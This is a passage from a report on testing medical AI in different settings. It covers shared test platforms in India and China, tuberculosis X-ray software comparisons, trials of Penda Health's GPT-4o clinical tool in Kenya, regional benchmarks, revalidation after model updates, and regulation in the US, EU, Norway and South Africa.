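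The plan had already collapsed near the start of 2025, however, by Anderson's account, when the new administration still seemed open to CHAI's ideas. He told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals cared more about monitoring models they already used than about testing them before purchase. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson was defending a change of course, but the empty pipeline at BeeKeeperAI also suggests that demand was weak.

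CHAI then turned to certifying companies that help hospitals manage their AI, but in February 2026 it told those companies to stop calling themselves certified. Fierce Healthcare does not name any product that the laboratories had tested. The closest successor is a smaller project by the American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health to validate models for heart disease.

CHAI is still active. In July 2026 it launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). By December, several states were setting up "sandboxes", supervised settings for testing health AI. In Hughes's interview *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026), Anderson said the industry's biggest obstacle was the lack of proof that products work, which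 is proof the laboratories were supposed to supply.

### India's BODH platform

The Indian government is building a shared test, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH), which will score models on data from Indian patients before health programmes use them at scale. Sunil Kumar Barnwal heads the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme and digital health network. He argues that models trained abroad may not work well in India because disease patterns, demographics and medical practice differ (Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026)).

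Under an agreement signed in September 2024, the engineering university IIT Kanpur develops the platform and the National Health Authority will operate and govern it, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The test data are to come from hospitals on the national network, which had linked 1.04 billion records to 930 million patient accounts by July 2026 (Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026)).

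Ang reported in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that the original plan promised benchmarks anyone could verify. The health minister launched BODH in February 2026, but three months later officials still described it as under development. They also linked it to automating insurance claims, and the public scheme handles nearly 40,000 of these a day. A model that reads claims documents well may be useless for diagnosis, so a clinic would need to know which task a BODH score refers to.

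The government's descriptions, published by the Press Information Bureau in March (*Trust, Diversity and Inclusion*, 2026) and July, do not include the number of products tested, any results or who will pay for a test.

### Sending the model to the data

BODH relies on a federated design, in which patients' records stay at the hospitals that created them. Federated evaluation works as follows:

1. The participating hospitals agree on a data format and a reference standard, and each prepares a set of its own patients with known diagnoses.
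2. The developer submits a finished model, and the platform sends a copy to every hospital.
3. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients and counts the correct and incorrect answers.
4. The hospitals return only these counts or scores, and the organiser combines them.

The organiser has to combine the hospitals' results with care. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cases at a large hospital and 10 of 20 at a small one. Averaging the two percentages gives a sensitivity of 70%, but the model found 100 of 120 cases, or 83%. Neither figure shows that the model missed half the cases at the small hospital, so the organiser should also publish each site's result. AUROC is harder to combine because it compares every ill patient with every healthy one, including patients at different hospitals. The organiser can still reconstruct it if each hospital returns its counts at a series of thresholds.

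In federated learning, the hospitals in the same network train the model on their patients and return its adjusted internal weights instead of test scores. The government's July description of BODH covers only this kind of training. A platform that both trains and tests models must keep the patients used for training out of the test, or the scores will be too high.

IIT Kanpur (2026) reports a pilot of federated evaluation at a five-day competition in January 2026. The competition drew 374 registrations, 208 from individuals and 166 from teams. Entrants built models to estimate bone age from images or to detect cataracts or diabetic retinopathy. The organisers scored the models against "Golden Datasets" and awarded prizes from a pool of 1.2 million rupees to the most accurate. The announcement does not give the winning scores, how many models entrants finished, or how many hospitals and patients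 the datasets cover. The pilot is evidence that the software can run a contest, but not that any of the models would work in a clinic.

Nisheeth Srivastava, who leads the work on BODH at IIT Kanpur, expects it to replace randomised trials as the default way for third parties to audit health AI, in India and globally (Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*). But a test set cannot show whether patients are better off, as a trial can, because it measures only whether the model's answers are right. In Punjab, for example, few of the referred patients were known to have seen an eye doctor, and testing the model on stored photographs would not have revealed this. The more modest claim that BODH could give regulators statistically sound accuracy tests at low cost is plausible if the hospitals' diagnoses are reliable.

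### The test base in Zhejiang

China's national test base for medical AI opened in Hangzhou in December 2025. Zhejiang Daily reporter 林 (2026) writes in *从实验室到诊室，医学AI要过几道关* that the base sells access to data, lends out a model, finds hospitals for trials and runs tests. It holds more than 40 billion items of health data from institutions ranging from provincial hospitals to village clinics, and has turned some of them into 51 datasets.

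The base set up a joint testing laboratory with Peking Union Medical College and a national research academy for information technology. Previously, hospitals and companies had each used their own data and standards, which made products hard to compare. Nearly 300 senior specialists from top-tier hospitals, covering 64 clinical specialties, helped create 22 test sets. By August 2026, the laboratory had scored 67 Chinese and foreign models on them.

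The test covers more models than any of the other three examples, and they are mainstream large models for medicine. The project's leader compares it to an exam written by experts. A model that passes may still misread X-rays from a particular county hospital. The specialists come from top-tier hospitals, so the questions may reflect patients there more than patients at a village clinic, even though the base holds data from both.

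The newspaper report does not mention who pays for the tests or whether the scores are public. Both matter because the base offers its own medical model, Ant Anzhen'er, to more than 500 hospitals, companies and research institutes. If that model is among the 67, the base has an interest in the result. The base also prepares datasets for training and testing, so buyers need to know that it keeps them separate.

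### The tuberculosis image archives

Tuberculosis control has the longest record of publishing comparisons between named products. WHO shares this work with the Stop TB Partnership, which coordinates international efforts against the disease, and FIND, which evaluates diagnostic tests. Researchers collect X-rays from people who have also given sputum samples, then run several products on the same images.

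*The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* (Geric, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reviews these comparisons. WHO based its 2021 recommendation partly on a test of three products on 3,727 X-rays from Pakistan, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia. A study in Bangladesh compared five products on 23,954 people with symptoms, and the studies in Vietnam and South Africa described earlier each compared 12. Unlike the Chandigarh eye-screening study, the published results name the products, so a tuberculosis programme can see which did best.

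The images behind these results come from separate surveys and clinics, not a single archive. Geric and colleagues, some of whom work for the Stop TB Partnership or FIND, do not identify who stores the images or who paid for each comparison. They do ask whether countries and patients keep control of their data, since most of the users are in poorer countries and the companies selling the software are in wealthy ones.

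The Stop TB Partnership and FIND also run a product registry, which listed 17 products at the time of the review. Only two were in the catalogue of the Global Drug Facility, the main international supplier of tuberculosis equipment. A product could therefore do well in a published comparison and still be hard for a programme to buy through the Facility. WHO has since approved six products after tests on FIND's platform.

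### What sharing saves

Most of the cost of testing a model comes from finding patients and establishing who is ill. Sputum tests for a tuberculosis study at 2% prevalence would cost $90,000, so twelve developers running separate studies would spend more than $1 million. If all twelve products were tested on the same X-rays, the sputum tests would still cost $90,000 in total, or $7,500 per product, and adding a thirteenth product would cost very little.

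Testing products on the same patients also makes the comparison fairer. When two products are tested in separate studies, a buyer cannot tell whether the one with the higher score is better or was tested on easier cases. Blum, who sells an alternative to hospitals running head-to-head evaluations alone, argues that they would find this very hard, if not impossible. The small Boston hospitals had too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity, which supports his point.

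These savings apply mainly to choosing between products. Every tuberculosis programme still has to set its own threshold, and Geric and colleagues warn that some places lack the resources and data to do so. A shared archive of data from patients like the programme's own could provide a reasonable starting point.

### Patients missing from the test set

A national test set can still omit conditions found in some districts. Datta's *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat* describes a chest X-ray model that was 95% accurate on test data at a private hospital in Delhi. At a rural health centre in neighbouring Sonipat, where the X-ray machine was older and the mix of lung diseases different, its reports were so poor that the project shut down. The centre had no radiologist on site, so nobody noticed the errors until the research team checked the reports. Datta does not name the hospital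 or the product and gives no figures for Sonipat, so the example illustrates the risk but does not show how far accuracy fell.

A clinic can contribute to BODH's federated network only if it has digital records with reliable diagnoses. This condition weakens the argument BODH's defenders would make, that the network can add Sonipat to the test and provide coverage no single hospital's data could match. In June 2026, the Indian government launched simple record-keeping software for small clinics. By early July, more than 2,200 facilities had joined and had produced about 1,633 records, an average of less than one each. The software was only weeks old, so the number should grow, but for now such clinics are barely represented.

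Even a large amount of test data can have gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) analysed 18,707 health questions from six public test sets for chatbots. The sets had too few questions about certain groups of patients, long-term illness, clinical documents and mental health crises. Almost three-quarters of the questions were low-risk, and nearly all the high-risk ones came from two of the six sets. The study recommends publishing a standard profile of what each test set covers.

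*InclusionMed* (2026) sets six criteria for choosing medical test sets for a shared collection. One is whether a candidate adds something the collection lacks, such as another population, language, region or level of resources. This would help a buyer in Sonipat see that a test had left out rural clinics, though someone would still have to test the model in those clinics. Tuberculosis software has a similar gap, since some companies market it for children but Geric and colleagues found no published validation in that age group.

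### Leaks and lucky winners

If a model is trained on the patients used to test it, its score measures how well it remembers them instead of how skilled it is. *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018), an early international proposal for testing medical AI, therefore based its design on a secret test set, while encouraging hospitals to release other data for training. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety test for general AI models and lists further precautions. Organisers can withhold the test questions, mark them with a unique identifier, and have developers sign agreements not to train on them.

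Secrecy does not prevent luck. Suppose 100 equally good models, each 90% accurate in the long run, take the same test of 500 images. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If the models' errors were independent, the highest of the 100 scores would be about 93% on average. A health ministry that chose the top-scoring model would expect 93% and get 90%. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, which reduces this gap, but letting developers resubmit after seeing their scores widens it. IIT Kanpur's plan for BODH included a database designed to guard against this kind of statistical dredging. A simpler precaution is to test the few best models again on new patients.

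Keeping a test set secret also makes it harder for buyers to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. BODH's developers describe a "trilemma" between openness, coverage and reliability, which they claim to resolve with centrally held private test sets and the national network. An organiser can publish the patients' ages, diseases, types of clinic and equipment without releasing the images. But a hospital would still have to trust the quality of the diagnoses, and the mislabelled figures from Punjab show why outsiders should be able to check the counts.

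### Old patients and new software

By 2023, newer versions had replaced all the tuberculosis products that WHO evaluated for its 2021 recommendation. Geric and colleagues cite two studies in which updated products did better than their predecessors, and another in which accuracy at the same threshold changed between versions. Testers can run each new version on an archive of X-rays, and a single programme can do the same with the X-rays it has stored.

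Retesting a product on archived data can reveal changes in the software but not in the patients. An archive of X-rays from 2019 contains nobody with COVID-19, so a product could have kept the same score on it in 2021 while giving more false alarms in clinics. Organisers can reduce this problem by periodically replacing part of the test set, as *AILuminate* proposes for its own prompts. They would then have to confirm the diagnoses of the added patients, which is the expensive part, and retest older products to keep the comparison fair.

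Testing on stored images also misses problems in the clinic, such as the sunlit examination rooms in Punjab. The Zhejiang base partly addresses this by matching companies with hospitals. One resident company, Huiyuntong, arranged to work with five hospitals to learn whether its products suited different departments and doctors' habits. Five willing hospitals may differ from those that buy the product later, but working with them is closer to local revalidation than testing on stored images is.

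### Pooling results after deployment

A results registry could detect changes in patients and clinics. The Dutch heart-valve registry, which records deaths at several hospitals, is an example of the data it would need. CHAI has announced an "AI outcomes registry", but Fierce Healthcare reports no results from it.

The main benefit of pooling results would be finding problems sooner. A hospital with 30 cases of a disease a year can measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about 11 percentage points. Twenty such hospitals together have 600 cases and can measure it to within 2.4 points. If a software update lowered sensitivity to 80% everywhere, the drop would be visible in the pooled figures within months, while any one hospital might attribute its extra missed cases to chance. A failure at a single hospital would be much harder to see in the pooled figures, since its 30 cases would hardly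 affect the total.

Besides sending in their routine records, hospitals would need to test some of the patients whom the software cleared and record when staff acted on an alert. Otherwise, the problems that arose in Manila and with sepsis alerts would recur. This work takes staff time at every site, and the hospitals least able to spare it are often those whose patients are missing from the test sets.

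## A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most models described so far answer one question about one kind of input, such as whether an X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis. A large language model can reply to whatever a user types because it was trained on vast amounts of text. A clinic without specialists can use the same model for coughs, rashes and pregnancies, but this range of uses makes it hard to validate.

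Suppliers disclose little about their training text, so nobody can do what the Dutch heart-valve researchers did and compare a clinic's patients with the patients described in it. The tool has no single target disease, so it has no overall sensitivity or specificity. A clinic that rents the model over the internet does not control when the supplier changes it.

Researchers have repeatedly studied one such tool at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, deliver most of the care.

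### How Penda's staff adapted the tool

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second version works. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to the model with written instructions, called a prompt. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of suitable replies. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the officer can choose to open, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can overrule.

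The threshold for a red alert depends on the wording of the prompt. In early tests, the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda's staff made the instructions more lenient. They added examples so that missing vital signs would still trigger a red alert, and stopped the tool from recommending tests the clinics could not do. They also watched officers at work, found that replies arrived too late to be useful, and rewrote the code to bring the average wait below three seconds.

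Officers who could see the alerts initially left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers who could not. Penda appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and told them how they compared with their peers. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it.

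### Fewer errors in the notes

The study ran in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult, so 57 officers had it and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool.

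The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

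In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have depended on Penda's staff as well as on OpenAI's model.

The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. They also saw only the notes, which were longer when officers had the tool. An officer who writes down more of what they did can appear to have given better care.

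Patients reported no clear difference in recovery. When Penda called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. About 60% of patients did not respond, and the study was too small to confirm a difference of that size. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis.

### Harmful advice that an earlier audit had not found

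Before expanding the tool, Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version, which officers consulted by clicking a button. One case had too little documentation to assess, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reached a different result for the same version. The team came from a Kenyan research programme, the global health organisation PATH and Penda itself. They had 30 Kenyan doctors review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 that they considered major safety concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

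If 7.8% of replies were harmful by the standards of Penda's team, the chance of finding none in 99 would be less than one in 1,000. The two groups must have used different standards, or the replies must have changed. One of the doctors raised ten of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many were matters of judgement.

Officers adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Most of the major concerns involved model output that supported a mistake already in the notes. In those cases, an officer who changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, which may explain some of the difference.

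### The randomised trial

A later trial of the second version focused on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

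Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of the 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

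The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Against a baseline of about 20 failures per 1,000, that range still includes a worthwhile improvement. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions.

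The notes improved, as in the earlier study. Kenyan family doctors were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

The model cost about four cents per patient, not including the cost of building and maintaining the tool, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

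A 14-day measure can miss benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent the child home, the mistake might not have been discovered within two weeks. One case cannot establish how often a 14-day measure misses such benefits.

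### Doctors who saw the patients in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether better notes mean better care, using 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

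| Source of evidence | Effect of the model's feedback |
|---|---|
| Health workers | They found it helpful and changed prescriptions for 54% of patients |
| Academic doctors who read the notes | They rated the revised plans more favourably |
| Doctors who had examined the patients | They saw little or no improvement |
| Laboratory tests | Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions, and detected no significantly greater number of cases |

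Neither the model nor a doctor who reads only the notes can detect a symptom that the health worker missed. Giving the model the symptoms recorded by the clinic's doctor improved its feedback, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

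These results weaken the evidence from Penda's ratings of notes, but they do not show that AI Consult had no effect. The Kano tool was a prototype, and Penda's officers had more clinical training and about seven weeks of coaching. Because of a coding error, the Kano doctors always saw the unrevised plan first during the opening weeks, so only their ratings from 491 visits count. The Kano study could not measure the tool's effect on health because every patient received the doctor's treatment. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study.

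A trial in Pakistan had a more favourable result. LUMS, a university whose staff helped run the trial, reports that 58 doctors took part after 20 hours of training in using AI and spotting its mistakes. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources. These scores don't show whether patients would have done better.

Penda's clinics have reliable digital records and laboratories, which many public clinics lack. Researchers have begun to study less well-equipped settings:

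- *Kenya.* Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, introduced a tool for newborn care at two public facilities.
- *Nigeria.* PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) announced a trial of a free telephone line that answers health workers' questions.
- *Rwanda.* Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, planned to test models on recorded consultations between community health workers and patients.

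### Where local conditions caused mistakes

Population shift is harder to define for a language model than for an X-ray model, but its effects are often easy to recognise. The examples in the table come from Penda's records and comments by its officers. The last column lists suggested changes to the prompt.

| What differs locally | What happened at Penda | What staff could add to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
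| Language | The model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition" | A list of local abbreviations |
| Normal values | It flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level | The altitude and the expected range |
| Drugs and tests | It suggested some that the clinics did not have | Current lists of both |
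| Guidelines | Officers wanted advice on meningitis and heart attacks to follow Kenyan guidelines | The relevant passages |

Such mistakes were uncommon. In Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, 99% of replies agreed with local guidelines, even though Penda had not yet added those guidelines to the tool. The doctors judged that the diagnostic reasoning fully fitted the patient's circumstances, including local disease patterns, in 94% of cases. But officers lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not suit their clinic, and may then have ignored good advice too.

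A deployer can correct many of these problems by rewording the model's instructions. Unlike transfer learning, this doesn't require access to the model's internals or a large set of labelled patients, but the deployer still has to check that the new wording works. Some replies at Penda also reflected the wording of the instructions more than the patient's needs, a problem called *prompt overfitting*.

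Language problems are harder to correct with a list. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) cites a Rwandan comparison in which models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower out of five in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still outscored local clinicians. Kenyan staff write their notes in English, but consultations often mix several languages, so a tool that listened to patients would need a separate test.

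### What regional benchmarks measure

A clinic that cannot run its own study can look at how models score on a benchmark, a shared set of questions. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* describes AfriMed-QA as the first large English-language set of African medical multiple-choice questions. Models performed differently on its African questions than on questions derived from American medical exams, probably in part because diseases, symptoms and health services differ. Multiple-choice questions also list the possible answers, which a model would not have when assessing a patient.

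Mwaniki and colleagues built a benchmark closer to clinical work. In three Kenyan counties, 145 nurses wrote 7,606 scenarios based on their practice. After removing unsuitable scenarios and poor answers, the team sampled 507 scenarios, covering areas from newborn care to mental health. Five models and 51 Kenyan doctors answered these scenarios, and six family doctors rated the answers without being told who had written them.

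The models' average scores for following medical guidelines were between 4.25 and 4.72 out of five, compared with 2.86 for the doctors. OpenAI's o3 did best on most measures, and scored 4.86 for taking account of local culture and resources, compared with the doctors' 4.33. Newer models have appeared since these, which were available in mid-2025, but the scores are already so high that it would be hard to tell from this benchmark whether a newer model is better.

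The design of the comparison favoured the models. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote brief answers by hand as if advising a nurse. The prompt told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The models' typical answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words, compared with 100 for the doctors, so they had more room to mention every precaution.

Other regional benchmarks come from organisations with products of their own. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tests how models triage fevers of unclear cause in Nigerian primary care. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), funded by Iyawo Health, draws on data from 19 health centres in Oyo State. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) tests models that the researchers' own organisation, HelpMum, adapted for Nigeria. On 100 questions about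 maternal health, further training on more than 36,000 question-and-answer pairs raised the overall rating by 4.9%. That result could help a clinic choose between the base and fine-tuned models, but it does not show how many mothers would receive better care.

None of these studies tested whether models with higher benchmark scores achieve better results with patients. The Kenyan evidence gives some reason to doubt it, because all five models outscored doctors on most measures, yet AI Consult, which runs on a different OpenAI model, did not clearly reduce treatment failures. A benchmark scores a model's reply to a written case, but in a clinic someone must first notice and record the right symptoms, then decide whether to follow the advice. Benchmarks are therefore a good way to reject poor models and choose which others to test locally, but a high score does not replace the local test.

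### Validated in March, replaced in June

Suppose a clinic finishes validating a tool like AI Consult in March. It has saved the notes from 600 visits, the model's replies and local doctors' ratings of those replies. In June the supplier replaces the model. The clinic can keep the same prompt, but the new model may respond to it differently, much as an update to tuberculosis software can change its scores.

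| Result from March | Does it still hold in June? |
|---|---|
| The doctors' judgements about how to treat the 600 patients | Yes, unless guidelines or available drugs have changed |
| How often staff made mistakes without the tool | Mostly, if the staff and patients are similar |
| The share of visits with a red alert | No |
| The share of replies with harmful or invented content | No |
| The time staff wait for a reply | No |
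| Fewer treatment errors when staff use the tool | Only as an expectation, because it depends on the model and the staff |

The clinic cannot quickly remeasure the last result. Detecting another reduction like Penda's, from 57% to 49%, would take about 750 rated visits with the tool and 750 without, and more once the analysis allows for similarities between visits to the same officer. A short test can still find out whether the new model gives worse advice or disrupts the clinic:

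1. **Replay the saved visits.** Staff run the 600 sets of notes through the new model. They must use the notes as they stood before the old model gave its advice, because the final notes may already include its corrections. If red alerts rise from 20% to 30% of visits, staff will face 18 a day instead of 12.
2. **Review the differences.** Local doctors read the visits where only one version raised a red alert, plus a random 100 of the others, without knowing which version wrote each reply. If 90 visits differ, this means reading 190 cases, or about 32 hours' work at ten minutes each.
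3. **Try known problems.** Staff keep a fixed list of local abbreviations, unavailable drugs and normal oxygen levels for the altitude. They add dangerous cases that the tool must flag, such as an infant with low oxygen, and run each case several times in case the replies vary.
4. **Run the new model in silent mode.** Two weeks would cover about 840 new patients, and Penda built such a mode into AI Consult. This step provides fresh cases if staff have reworded the prompt to suit the saved ones, and it reveals slow replies.
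5. **Switch it on and watch.** Staff track unresolved red alerts and safety reports, and turn the tool off if either rises sharply.

The 100 random visits in the second step would be too few to prove that the model is safe. Even if doctors found no harmful advice in them, the true rate among such visits could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic could also use the test to check whether staff notice bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a Pakistani trial that compared doctors given some erroneous recommendations with doctors given error-free ones. The clinic could make the same comparison among its staff, using invented patients.

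AI Consult is designed so that any general language model can replace GPT-4o, which makes switching easy. Testing the new model is easier if the supplier keeps both versions available for a few weeks. If the old model is no longer available, the clinic can still compare the new replies with the old model's saved replies, but it should not use the tool with patients until the test is finished.

Clinics also need to record which version of the model they tested. Agweyu and colleagues list the May 2025 release of GPT-4o for their trial, but enrolment began on 22 April, so either the label is imprecise or the officers who saw the first patients used an earlier release. They call their results a "temporal benchmark" because newer models may perform differently.

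A clinic can avoid unplanned changes by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer it controls. Two of the models in the Kenyan benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, are open-weight. Mwaniki and colleagues paid $2.50 an hour to host MedGemma, or $60 a day if it runs around the clock. At four cents a patient, the clinic with 60 patients a day would pay $2.40 a day to rent a model like Penda's. MedGemma may be small enough to run on modest local hardware, which would cost less, but the clinic would need someone to maintain it and would have to repeat the test whenever it chose to upgrade.

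## Who is legally obliged to test, and who can afford to

The clinic in the last example retests its software because its managers choose to. Suppose an American company makes software that reads chest X-rays, sells it in the United States, and then offers it to hospitals in Norway, India and South Africa. Each country has rules about what the company must show before a sale, but these rules seldom require anyone to test the software on the buyer's own patients.

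### American evidence for American patients

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA says a company should explain how its test patients represent the people the device is meant for, including in age, sex, ethnicity, disease severity, other illnesses and the equipment that produced their images. The test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and gives at least three geographically diverse American sites as an example of what may be enough. It also wants separate results for relevant patient groups.

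The FDA is wary of evidence from abroad. A company that tests its software on foreign patients should compare them with American patients, and compare medical practice and the disease's prevalence and usual course in the two places. The FDA warns that AI devices may be more sensitive than traditional ones to quirks in their data, and so may need a larger share of American test patients. Devices in the highest risk class need premarket approval, which is a stricter process. The FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* allows approval on foreign data alone only if the data apply to the American population and medical practice.

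The draft is not legally binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, the technology behind tools like Penda's.

All these questions are about protecting patients in the United States. A company could follow every recommendation without testing its software on anyone in India or South Africa. A foreign hospital can learn something from the American evidence if the company publishes its test sites, scanners and subgroup results, but few companies do.

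### Europe's rule on geographical setting

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating population shift directly. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting for which the provider intends the system. Under Article 42, a provider is presumed to have met this second requirement if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting.

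The Act does not specify how small a setting must be. A provider might treat the whole EU as one, although the heart-valve models described earlier performed differently across five hospitals in the Netherlands alone. The rule also covers only the setting the provider intends, so a company that sells only to Europeans has no duty under it to consider patients in Zambia.

Article 26 sets separate duties for deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. It must also ensure that its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It could break this rule by feeding the software images from a type of scanner that the instructions exclude. But the Act does not oblige a hospital to measure the software's sensitivity on its own patients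 before using it. Any importer must check that the provider has completed the conformity assessment and the paperwork, but this check does not involve testing the product.

None of these duties applies to the X-ray software yet. They were due to cover AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives two new dates:

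- 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. This covers most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

The rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of nearly all of the Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, reports that during the negotiations over the postponement, the European Parliament also wanted to move the AI requirements into device law. The member states' governments wanted to keep both sets of rules, and they prevailed. The industry now hopes to get the change through a revision of the device laws. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International,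 argues that such a change would leave medical AI labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful high-risk obligations. If the revision passes as the Commission proposed, the rule on geographical setting may never apply in its present form to the X-ray software.

### Norway gives the check to the hospital

Until 2028 the company needs a CE mark under the EU's device laws, which Norway also applies. Helsedirektoratet has warned that this mark does not show how a product will perform on local patients, so the warning applies to imports like this one.

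Helsedirektoratet bases the hospital's responsibility on a general duty to provide sound care, which applied to Norwegian health services long before AI. It advises hospitals to match the amount of testing to the risk, with more for software that acts with little human supervision. It also advises them to repeat all or part of the test whenever the supplier updates the software. If the software works poorly for one group of patients, the hospital must plan how to give that group proper care.

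A hospital also needs a legal basis for using patients' records in the test. Asking every patient for consent is often impractical, so Norwegian law has exemptions for internal quality assurance. Hospitals that have bought a system together may be able to share data under a similar exemption. If the supplier helps with the test, the hospital must first sign a data processing agreement with it. This legal work takes time even when the test is small, and it would be hard for a hospital without a lawyer.

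### How South Africa relies on foreign approvals

A smaller regulator cannot repeat every review that the FDA or a European body has done. A manager at the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) told Medical Brief that South Africa uses more than 200,000 medical devices. Assuming two working days per device, which is probably too low, one person would need about 1,800 years to review them all.

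Regulators therefore practise reliance. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2025), a draft for public comment, defines this as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision. The draft describes four ways of doing it:

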